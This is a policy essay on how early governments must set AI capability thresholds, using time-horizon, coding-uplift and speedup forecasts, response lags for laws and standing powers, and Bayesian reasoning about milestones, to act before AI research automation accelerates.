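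Emergency plans shorten the time between an order and its effect. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research workloads. Without such a plan, an operator who receives an order has to find out which jobs count as research and which serve hospitals or banks. That could take days or weeks, though nobody has measured it. Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring some automated research systems to run on isolated networks, so that copies are less likely to be running elsewhere when an order comes.

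IFP proposes that CAISI write guidelines in advance for IFP's conditional form of pacing, including how to move researchers and computing power to other work without ruining the companies. IFP expects the planning to be more valuable than the resulting document. War games, which Chan and colleagues recommend, would test such plans and might reveal, for instance, that two agencies each expect the other to issue the order. It's hard to estimate how many days these exercises would save, since they help by improving the other preparations.

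### The case against standing powers

A government that can act within days can also make a serious mistake that quickly, for example by reacting to an AI milestone that turns out to be a false alarm. In 1976 American officials feared that a strain of swine flu found at an army base would cause a pandemic. The pandemic never came, but they vaccinated more than 40 million people in eleven weeks before stopping because some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness.

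Deliberate abuse may be harder to prevent. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. During a rapid acceleration, even a few months' lead could give that company an enormous advantage. IFP similarly says that new measures should not create a regulatory apparatus that concentrates power in a small group of companies.

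These objections are strongest against broad powers that let officials choose their targets, and weaker against a rule that applies the same measured threshold and consequence to every large developer. An order could also lapse after 60 days unless a court renewed it. This safeguard would use no lead time, because the court would review the order while it was in force. Requiring court approval first would protect companies better but would lengthen the authorising stage.

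Waiting also has risks. IFP expects that if serious harm occurs before governments have a plan, public pressure could lead to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. A narrow power that is carefully prepared and debated in advance seems less likely to do damage than one that a frightened legislature writes in a hurry.

### Response lags by type of response

The estimates below start when officials have evidence they trust. For new law, the low estimate is the year SB 53 took, the middle estimate adds the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait to eight months for passage, and the high estimate is the time the EU AI Act took. Emergency statutes such as the Coronavirus Act could be much faster, but they need an emergency that everyone can see.

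For existing powers, all three figures include the five months from the break-in to the earliest likely date for the Commission's investigations. The time added after that is zero for a company that gives in within days, three and a half months for a settlement like TikTok's, and two years for a contested case. The figures for standing powers all come from the 737 MAX, so they apply only if a company can comply as fast as an airline can park a plane. That is realistic for withdrawing a single model but probably not for limiting the pace of research.

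On these figures, the six months in the earlier example is probably too short for a government to act under existing powers, unless the company gives in early, and far too short to pass a new law. A government with a standing power could respond faster, provided its order was simple to carry out.

| Type of response | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | 12 months | 26 months | 63 months |
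| Existing powers, used after an event | 5 months | 8.5 months | 29 months |
| Voluntary agreement with companies | 5.5 months (auditors hired) | 6.5 months (internal standards in place) | No deadline (audits finished) |
| Standing powers, ready for use | 3 days | 3.3 months | 4.5 months |

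## Placing the threshold by working backwards

Even with a standing power, a government needs about a year between a milestone and its end point. The favourable estimate of the detection lag is 8 months and the middle estimate of the response lag for a standing power is 3.3 months, so 12 months leaves a margin of only three weeks. With existing powers, the response lag is 8.5 months, so 18 months leaves a margin of a month and a half. If the response requires a new law, the government needs 34 months without any margin.

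Once a government knows its total lag, it can find the right threshold by scheduling backwards, as a builder does from a completion date:

1. Fix the end point.
2. Choose the response that has to be working by then.
3. Add up the detection lag, the response lag for that measure and a margin for surprises.
4. Go back that far from the end point.
5. Find the value that the indicator will have on that date. That value is the threshold.

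The first two steps depend on each other, because the last useful moment to intervene differs between measures. A government may have to go through the list several times before the end point is right for the response.

For an indicator that doubles every d months, with a total lag of L months, the last two steps reduce to one formula:

threshold = value at the end point / 2^(L/d)

This calculation doesn't use the indicator's present value. If AI reaches every level a year later than expected, the trigger also goes off a year later, so the government doesn't need to forecast the date of the end point. It still has to forecast how fast the indicator will grow during the last L months.

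The table applies the procedure to three indicators, using a formula from the closed-form model for the third.

| Indicator and end point | Threshold 12 months before | Threshold 18 months before | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, one-month task (167 working hours) | 17 hours | 5.2 hours | 27 hours (November 2026) |
| Coding uplift, Automated Coder at 20x | 4.6x | 2.6x | 2x (August 2026) |
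| Speedup multiple, tenfold pace | 1.2x | None | 1.7x (October 2026) |

### A month-long task

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. If a government needs a year to put its measures in place and wants them working before AI can do month-long (167-hour) tasks with a 50% success rate, it must start when time horizons reach a tenth of that length, about 17 hours. The best public models were already at 27 hours at the time of the report. At a steady rate of growth, they passed 17 hours in early September 2026 and will reach 167 hours in early September 2027, nine and a half months after the report.

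With a lag of 18 months, the threshold is 5.2 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had almost certainly passed by February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The same interval includes 17 hours, so nobody could tell in February whether the model had also passed the 12-month threshold. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. A government relying on those tests would have had no reliable measurements from just below the 17-hour threshold upward. Preparing a trigger therefore requires developing longer tasks before models reach the threshold.

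Many research projects take longer than a month, so a government might reasonably choose a later end point. Chan and colleagues extrapolate a similar trend and project that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the end point is a three-month project, or about 500 hours, the 12-month threshold rises to 50 hours, which models would reach in late February 2027. Even then, models have already passed the 18-month threshold of about 16 hours.

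Task length is a poor guide to some other end points. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. It prefers to extrapolate coding uplift instead.

### Coding uplift and the Automated Coder

An Automated Coder might be the right end point for a government that wants inspectors in place while a company's engineers still understand its code. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple way to forecast its arrival. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift was 2x in August, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x.

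Uplift minus 1 is therefore 19 at the end point. Twelve months earlier it is 19/2^(12/5), or 3.6, so the 12-month threshold is 4.6x. Eighteen months earlier it is about 1.6, so the 18-month threshold is 2.6x. On these estimates the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028, so uplift would have reached 2.6x in late November 2026 and would reach 4.6x in May 2027. This is the only one of the three examples in which the 12-month threshold is still in the future.

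The inputs are debatable. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Anthropic's staff surveys imply about two months, because reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Correcting for an unusually strong model lengthens this to about three and a half months, which lowers the thresholds to 2.8x and 1.5x. The project's full model puts the Automated Coder at 32x instead of 20x, which would raise the thresholds to 6.9x and 3.6x if the doubling time stayed at five months.

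A government would also have to specify in law how to measure uplift, including which survey or experiment to use. Otherwise, whoever chose the method would largely determine when the 4.6x threshold was reached. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x. If the gain above 1x doubles every five months, reaching 4.6x would take about six weeks from 4x and 21 months from 1.2x.

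Revenue would be easier to check, because companies' accountants already measure it. The AI Futures Project also uses it to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, because the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The project expects revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, so 12 months before the end point it would be a fifth to a seventh of its final level. Nobody knows that final level well, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company gives to customers. Even so, revenue gave an arrival date similar to those from uplift and time horizons.

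### A tenfold pace

For a speedup multiple that follows the closed-form model, the threshold m₁ comes from rearranging the formula for the time between two speedups:

1/m₁ = 1/m₂ + θg × L

With a tenfold end point, a lag of 12 months and θg at 0.060 a month, 1/m₁ is 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82, so the threshold is 1.2x. A lag of 18 months gives a value below 1x, so no threshold exists. The whole rise from 1x to 10x takes 15 months in this model, so a government that needs 18 months must act three months before AI starts to speed up research.

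Lifland and colleagues derived a pace of 1.7x from METR's findings at Anthropic. Starting from that pace, the closed-form model gives 8.1 months to a tenfold pace. This figure is rough because the model assumes full automation, but the pace appears to have passed 1.2x some time ago.

It would have been very hard to notice at the time. Even with little noise, the tuned test took 13 months to confirm a 1.4-fold speedup, and a 1.2-fold speedup would take longer. The detection lag in step 3 therefore depends on the threshold set in step 5. If an early threshold takes longer to detect, the total lag grows and the threshold has to move even earlier, where the speedup is smaller and harder to detect. With benchmark scores alone, this calculation may never settle on a workable threshold. Less noisy data from inside the companies could solve this problem, although such a small speedup may be weak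 evidence of what follows.

### Allowing for uncertainty

These calculations treat each quantity as a single number. When lead times and lags are uncertain, a government should choose the latest milestone at which the lead time exceeds the total lag with a high enough probability, say 90%. This probability replaces the margin in step 3, because using both would count the same caution twice.

Subtracting medians doesn't achieve this. Lifland's early 2026 forecast had a median of two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence. A government with a 12-month lag might conclude that it could wait until a year after Automated Coder to act. It would then be in time only if the interval turned out to be longer than the median, which by definition has a 50% chance.

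Lifland also gave a 30% chance that the interval would be less than a year. A lognormal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of time) that fits both figures gives a 10% chance that the interval will be less than 4.4 months. To be 90% sure of having 12 months' warning, a government would need a trigger about 7.6 months before the Automated Coder, nearly 20 months earlier than subtracting the medians implies. Using Kokotajlo's figures, the uplift at that point would be 7.6x, which matches the number of months only by coincidence.

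| Trigger (coding uplift) | Months before Automated Coder | Chance of being in time, 12-month lag | Chance of being in time, 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | 0 | 70% | 59% |
| 10x | 5.4 | 83% | 69% |
| 7.6x | 7.6 | 90% | 74% |
| 4.6x | 12 | Near certain | 85% |
| 3.9x | 13.6 | Near certain | 90% |

The time from each trigger to the Automated Coder is uncertain, but the table treats it as known exactly. The real probabilities are therefore less extreme, and "near certain" is too strong.

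Uncertainty about the lag matters too, but less. If the lag is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 20 months, its median is still 12, but the chance of success with a trigger at 7.6x falls to 86%. Restoring it to 90% requires a trigger at about 6x, which is reached two months earlier. A longer lag lowers the chance of success more than a shorter one raises it, because a government that would have acted in time anyway gains nothing by acting earlier.

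High confidence also reduces the importance of some disagreements between forecasters. These are the dates that Lifland and colleagues gave for the Automated Coder in August, with the latest start for a response that takes 12 months:

| Forecaster | Median arrival | 10% chance of arrival by | Latest start for 50% | Latest start for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 | November 2026 | January 2026 |
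| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2026 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 | January 2029 | June 2026 |

The three forecasters' medians are more than two years apart, but their starting dates for 90% confidence are within five months of each other, and all three dates had passed when the forecasts appeared. Even if Lifland is the cautious forecaster of the group, his forecast is not a reason to wait, because the starting date for 90% confidence depends on the early end of the distribution rather than the median.

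### Which inputs matter most

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of how long each task takes people. Those estimates leave out failed attempts and are sometimes based on only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the estimates could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

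Changing the doubling time by 10% still keeps the 12-month threshold for month-long tasks between 13 and 20 hours. The larger problem is knowing whether a model has passed that threshold. If the 27 hours reported in November were off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 hours, which would leave 14 months before month-long tasks, to 62 hours, which would leave 5 months.

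The kind of task matters even more. Naam's factor of 33 between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's own research work equals about five doublings, or 18 months. Faisal (2026) similarly reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement and has no checkable answer. If the end point is a month of real research work, the 12-month threshold is probably more than a year away.

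The next table shows how far each change would move the date of the 12-month threshold, which is early September 2026 in the original example.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| End point measured on real research work (Naam's factor of 33) | 18 months later |
| Time horizon doubles only every 210 days from now on | 9 months later |
| Total lag of 18 months | 6 months earlier |
| Measured horizons 2.3 times too high or too low (ErnestScribbler) | 4 months later or earlier |
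| End point of a two-month task | 3.6 months later |
| Progress accelerates as in the closed-form model | 3.4 months earlier |
| Doubling time 10% longer or shorter | 1 month later or earlier |

Governments control only the lag. Doubling the length of the task that AI must complete to count as dangerous moves the date by less than four months, although most of the argument about thresholds tends to be about this capability level. Settling whether the tests resemble real work would help much more.

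The speedup multiple depends most on r, the returns to research effort. With λ = 1, the 12-month threshold for a tenfold pace is 1.03x if r is 1.89, 1.6x if r is 1.39 and 4.5x if r is 1.07, assuming that progress reaches that pace. A 1.03x speedup is indistinguishable from none, while 4.5x is well above anything METR thought plausible for October.

A government can avoid estimating r and λ if it has two readings of the speedup multiple, m. In the model, 1/m falls by θg every month, so dividing the fall in 1/m between the readings by the number of months gives θg. Lifland and colleagues considered a case in which AI sped up progress by 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November. In that case, 1/m falls from 0.83 to 0.59 in six months, which makes θg about 0.041 and puts a tenfold pace 12 months after November. If the May figure was 1.1x, the wait is 9 months, and if it was 1.3x, 16 months. Small errors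 in the first reading change the estimate a lot, so a government would want to start measuring well before it needed the answer.

### When the doubling time changes

A threshold based on an outdated doubling time gives too little warning. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A government that assumed 210 days would have set its 12-month threshold for month-long tasks at 50 hours. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would go from 50 to 167 hours in just over six months. In general:

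warning received = warning planned × actual doubling time / assumed doubling time

Assuming 135 days would have put the threshold at 26 hours and given just under ten months of warning. Forecasters including Kokotajlo and Lifland had to make the same correction in April, shortening their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

However, it is easy to overreact to a single result. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, and by March thought that forecast was much too low. In November METR reported 27 hours, only a little above the January forecast, though it measured this on harder tasks.

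Extrapolating from past trends can also overestimate later progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time calculated from models that were crossing that easier range would be too short for later progress. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to linear, so recent models are a better basis for a threshold of 17 hours.

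If AI research automation keeps accelerating, even a correct recent doubling time will soon be out of date. Suppose the pace is 1.7x when an AI model reaches the threshold and then rises as in the closed-form model. A threshold set to give 12 months of warning then gives 6.9 months. One set to give 18 months gives only 8.2, because the extra six months of progress take less than six weeks at the faster pace. For month-long tasks, the nine and a half months left in November become about six.

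Coding uplift has the same problem, since the AI Futures Project expects uplift to double faster as AI takes over more coding tasks. If the doubling time averages three and a half months instead of five after uplift reaches the 4.6x threshold, that threshold gives a little over eight months of warning. A government could allow for this by calculating the threshold with the shortest doubling time it considers plausible, though the warning would then come earlier than necessary if progress stays steady.

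### When the threshold has already passed

Several of these thresholds are already in the past. A new law has a 34-month lag, so work on it should have begun in November 2024 to be ready when AI can do month-long tasks. A late start can still be useful, but the government has to change its plan.

Officials can start by recalculating the lag. Once they accept that AI has passed a threshold, the detection lag is over, and they can compare the time left with the response lag alone. If they had accepted the 27-hour figure on the day it came out, they would have had nine and a half months before AI could do month-long tasks. That is longer than the middle estimate of 8.5 months for a response under existing powers. If progress accelerates and only six months remain, a response under existing powers would typically take too long. A response under a standing power would still be in time, if such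 a power existed, and a voluntary agreement might be too.

A weaker measure that takes effect quickly can also give a stronger one time to take effect. Suppose that the end point is 9.5 months away without intervention, the strong measure needs another 12 months, and a standing power can halve the pace of progress after 3.3 months. The remaining 6.2 months of progress then take 12.4 months, so the end point is 15.7 months away. If a voluntary agreement halves the pace after 6.5 months instead, the end point is 12.5 months away, which is barely enough time for the strong measure. It would be hard to halve the pace through a voluntary agreement, though, because research can shift to other models, as it did at OpenAI in August.

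The alternative is to slow development enough to cover the lag. Stretching nine and a half months to 12 would require slowing progress by about a fifth, starting immediately. Stretching them to 18 would require slowing it by nearly half, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 6.8 months, close to the historical figure of 210 days. A government with an 18-month lag would therefore need to return progress to roughly its earlier speed, without stopping it.

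Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which would fix the doubling time more or less directly. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or substantial pacing, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Either policy would have its own response lag if governments had to impose it. Companies could slow down sooner voluntarily, but a delay like Anthropic's six weeks would gain only days.

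### Safety buffers at Anthropic

Companies face a smaller version of the scheduling problem, because a model may become dangerous between two rounds of tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, addressed this with a safety buffer. The company committed to testing its models every time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to design the tests to give warning while a dangerous model would still take six times as much effective compute.

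The buffer was deliberately larger than the interval between tests. A model that fell just short of the warning level in one test could be trained with up to four times as much effective compute before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of danger. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the fourfold increase would take about seven months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 would give the company another two months to act. At double that pace, the company would have only one month, because a buffer of fixed size in compute gets shorter in calendar time as progress accelerates.

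Anthropic's current policy relies on risk reports instead of a fixed buffer, along with an AI R&D threshold that also covers a doubling that is "about to" happen. The amount of warning this gives depends on how far ahead "about to" extends. In the closed-form model, a company at a 1.7x speedup is a month and a half from 2x, and a company at 1.16x is six months away. With reports every six months, Anthropic would have to count a company at 1.16x as "about to" reach 2x to be sure of giving notice beforehand.

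## Earlier milestones give more time but say less

A government that needs a year or more of warning has to pick an early milestone, but AI would pass most early milestones even if no rapid acceleration followed. Passing one is therefore weaker evidence of coming acceleration than passing a later one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weaker it is.

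The inputs in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that AI research automation will lead to rapid acceleration, and they watch for two milestones:

| Milestone | Chance of reaching it if acceleration follows | Chance of reaching it if not | Time left before the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 80% | 18 months |
| Late | 90% | 15% | 4 months |

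Out of 100 possible futures, 40 lead to acceleration. AI reaches the early milestone in 38 of those 40 and in 48 of the other 60, so officials who see it should put the chance of acceleration at 38/(38 + 48), or 44%. AI reaches the late milestone in 36 of the 40 and 9 of the 60, so the chance after that milestone is 36/(36 + 9), or 80%. Officials who wait for the late milestone can be much more confident, but they lose 14 of their 18 months of warning.

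The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of reaching the milestone with acceleration / chance without)

The fraction in brackets measures the milestone's diagnostic value. It is about 1.2 for the early milestone and 6 for the late one. If it is 1, reaching the milestone provides no evidence, even if the AI is impressive.

| Probability beforehand | After the early milestone | After the late milestone |
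|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 40% |
| 40% | 44% | 80% |
| 70% | 73% | 93% |

Even after the late milestone, a sceptic who started at 10% would still think that acceleration probably won't come. Sceptics may also think that AI would reach the late milestone in half of the futures without acceleration, rather than 15% of them, in which case they end up at only 17%. Toner and colleagues found this kind of disagreement at their workshop. The participants held different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation might not settle the dispute.

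Several early milestones together can look like stronger evidence than they are. Three independent milestones with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise a 40% probability to about 53%. But if AI reaches all three only because it has become good at coding, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 44%.

### The diagnostic value of real milestones

Nobody knows these percentages for real milestones, but a rough ranking is possible. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI adds research labour, extra labour adds research effort, and extra effort makes AI more capable. The main reasons to doubt rapid acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, concern the second and third links. A milestone that depends only on the first link would therefore occur whether or not acceleration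 followed.

AI writing most of a company's code is almost no evidence about whether rapid acceleration is near. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026, and a company would reach that level in any future where models program well. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more research. Programmers have more code than ever, but less of it reaches production. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that the success rate of software builds, the step that turns new code into a working program, has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low.

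Benchmark scores can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Todd pointed out that the jump at Anthropic's Mythos model might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

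Time horizons are closer to research work, but mainly to the parts with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI R&D.

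IFP cites an experiment that offers some evidence on the other side. Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. But that problem came with a way to measure success, and designing a useful evaluation doesn't. AI could therefore reach very long time horizons while people's judgement still limits the pace.

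A measured speedup is more informative because it depends on the whole research loop. Davidson takes METR's finding that the pace doubled at Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling from extra labour rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which the scarcest input sets the pace. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which slightly favours the view that acceleration will continue.

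Davidson also answers people who doubt that AI caused the speedup. If research effort grew less than METR thinks, each unit of effort produced more progress than expected, so the third link must be stronger. This argument is weaker if the speedup came from a one-time gain, such as the introduction of reasoning models, because such a gain may not recur.

The best evidence would be a speedup that keeps rising. In the closed-form model, a doubled pace reaches 3.1x three months later, whereas a speedup limited by compute would already be fading. Officials who waited ten months could easily distinguish the two cases, but if the pace were accelerating, it would have reached tenfold more than three months earlier.

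Earthquake warning systems have the same difficulty. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Sarah Minson and colleagues (2018) calculated the longest physically possible warning, assuming nobody can predict an earthquake's final size from its first moments. Strong shaking at a distance requires a large earthquake, which takes time to grow. People who want a warning only when strong shaking is certain therefore tend to get it too late to use. Those willing to act on a forecast of light shaking get longer warnings but also more unnecessary ones, which they can tolerate because getting under a table takes little effort.

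### Adoption, perceived speed and real speed

Self-reported uplift is the easiest milestone to collect data on, and it seems to fit the measured speedup at Anthropic. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress takes roughly a tenfold uplift in research labour. Software is only one source of progress, so it has to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments matter about as much as labour, the uplift to labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. The uplift must be higher still because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but METR's studies of productivity are a reason not to rely on the match.

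In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it was saving them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI. It still matters as evidence about self-reports, because it shows that people can adopt AI and believe it saves them time when it doesn't.

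METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but AI adoption made its results unreliable. According to METR (2026), more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they were unwilling to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person twenty hours. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. The trial therefore left out much of the work where AI helps most.

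Other methods avoid the refusals but have their own biases:

| METR study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | Time taken on developers' own tasks | 19% more with AI (2% to 39% more) |
| Trial, late 2025, returning developers | The same | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Trial, late 2025, new developers | The same | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | Time saved on tasks that seven METR staff did with AI | 1.5x to 13x |
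| Survey, February to April 2026 | Perceived speed | 3x (median) |
| Survey, February to April 2026 | Perceived value of work | 1.4x to 2x (medians of three questions) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | Speed with a newer model relative to an older one | 1.8x |

The transcript study covers only tasks that people chose to do with AI, so METR (2026) treats its figures as a soft upper limit on uplift. The survey of 349 technical workers measures speed and value separately. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard many times faster with AI, but might never have bothered to build it without AI. METR (2026) considers value closer to what matters for AI progress, and suspects that even the reported gains in value are too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that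 both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the most promising design. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse, and METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. A government could repeat the test with each new model. But the pilot used a single task with an easily checked result, and it measured the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from AI.

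In spring 2026, a trigger set at a twofold uplift would have gone off if officials had asked about speed, might have gone off if they had asked about value, and would not have gone off if they had relied on the late-2025 trial. Such measurement error reduces a milestone's diagnostic value. Suppose officials recognise the late milestone in 90% of the futures where AI reaches it, but also wrongly report it in 20% of those where AI doesn't. Acceleration would then follow 64% of their reports, compared with 80% if they made no mistakes. METR suggests asking about value, and asking managers instead of the people using the tools. These changes would be easy to make and might reduce the error.

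### The costs of acting early and of waiting

If the government in the example took strict measures whenever AI reached the early milestone, it would take them in 86 of 100 futures. In 48 of those 86, the measures would delay new medicines and economic growth with no benefit.

Early measures can also target the wrong problem. A government worried about fast progress in 2023 would probably have limited the size of pretraining runs and missed the reasoning models of 2024. IFP says people outside the AI companies still have a poor understanding of how reinforcement learning drives progress, so rules written today might become outdated in the same way.

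A false alarm also damages political credibility. If AI never reaches the late milestone without passing the early one, officials later see the late milestone in 45 of the 86 futures with an early alarm. The chance of acceleration is then 80%, but fewer people would listen to a second warning if officials had already imposed an expensive pause and abandoned it. Less careful developers would meanwhile have gained on those who complied. IFP warns that limits enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and that disadvantage would grow the longer the limits lasted.

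Waiting for the late milestone avoids most of these drawbacks but leaves only four months before rapid acceleration. If detection and response take longer than that, strict measures fail in all 40 futures where capabilities accelerate. In four of those futures the late milestone never appears, so a government that relies on it gets no warning.

Waiting may not bring certainty either. Even with access to Anthropic's data, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Waiting might even lead to worse decisions. Chan and colleagues expect that rapid progress could push officials into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

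### Thresholds first, or a pause now

IFP's conditional form of pacing would slow research only once a company crossed a threshold, and IFP doesn't argue that automation justifies slowing it today. In the meantime, IFP recommends measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, don't slow the spread of existing AI, don't penalise careful developers, are hard to misuse, and are worth having even if the danger never comes.

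The strength of this position is that people can accept it without agreeing on how likely acceleration is. Someone who puts the probability at 10% and someone who puts it at 70% can both support a better-staffed testing agency and stronger defences against cyberattacks. Crossing a threshold wouldn't stop AI development. Companies would shift researchers and chips to safety work or new applications, and IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The weakness is that a plan built on thresholds depends on how long policymakers would have to decide, which IFP lists among the questions that still need answers.

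The AI Futures Project would pause AI R&D as soon as possible. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the plan probably depends on an international agreement. A pause would give time for negotiations and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

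The strongest version of this argument doesn't require acceleration to be likely, because a government can end an unnecessary pause but nobody could undo a loss of control over superintelligence. Late milestones also wouldn't leave enough time to negotiate a treaty from scratch. Davidson is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating, but says full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and doesn't think society can handle that. If Davidson is right, some of the 48 false alarms in the example would have correctly warned of progress too fast for society to handle.

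Lifland was replying to Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland's plan allows for that risk, but whether an American pause would lead China to negotiate is a guess about Chinese politics, and tracking AI research milestones can't show if it is right.

### Cheap steps early, costly steps late

A government can avoid part of the trade-off by attaching different measures to different milestones. Early milestones would trigger steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as reporting requirements, inspectors and draft orders, while only a late milestone would trigger limits on research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would create one such reporting requirement. Companies would have to report internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can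 materially speed up or automate AI research.

The next table compares the average cost of several policies, as a percentage of the harm that rapid acceleration would do to an unprepared world. The figures are based on three assumptions: strict measures prevent all of the harm if they take effect in time, they cost the same whenever they start, and the cheap steps cost 1% of the harm.

| Policy | Strict measures cost 5% of the harm | Strict measures cost 20% of the harm |
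|---|---|---|
| No measures | 40% | 40% |
| Strict measures now | 5% | 20% |
| Strict measures at the early milestone | 6% | 19% |
| Cheap steps early, strict measures late, in time | 7% | 14% |
| Cheap steps early, strict measures late, too late | 43% | 50% |

If the burden of strict measures is very small compared with the harm, the best policy is to impose them now, which is roughly the AI Futures Project's view. If the burden is 20% of the harm, the staged policy is better, provided that the late step works in time. It beats acting at the early milestone only if the chance of being in time is at least 85%. The two positions therefore differ mainly over how bad acceleration would be and how fast a government can move, and less over how probable acceleration is. Waiting for the early milestone instead of acting now makes almost no difference in either column, because AI reaches that milestone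 in most futures anyway.

Whether the late step comes in time depends on what the government has prepared. The next calculation uses the favourable detection lag of 8 months, the middle estimate of 8.5 months for existing powers, and the 737 MAX figures for a standing power. It also assumes, optimistically, that continuous reporting by companies cuts the detection lag to one month.

| Preparation completed before the late milestone | Detection and response | Result with 4 months left |
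|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 months | 12.5 months too late |
| Standing power | 11.3 months | 7.3 months too late |
| Standing power and continuous reporting | 4.3 months | 9 days too late |
| Both, plus prior agreement on what evidence is enough | 1.1 months | 2.9 months to spare |

Only the last version works, and probably only for an order as simple as withdrawing one model. A government that prepares only a standing power still fails, even though it has taken the easy steps.

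The preparation also has to fit between the milestones, which are 14 months apart. If officials notice the early milestone at once and pass a law as quickly as California passed SB 53, they will have the standing power two months before they need it. If the law takes 26 months, the middle estimate, it arrives eight months after the end point. Waiting for the early milestone before starting makes little sense, since a step worth taking at 44% is almost always worth taking at 40%.

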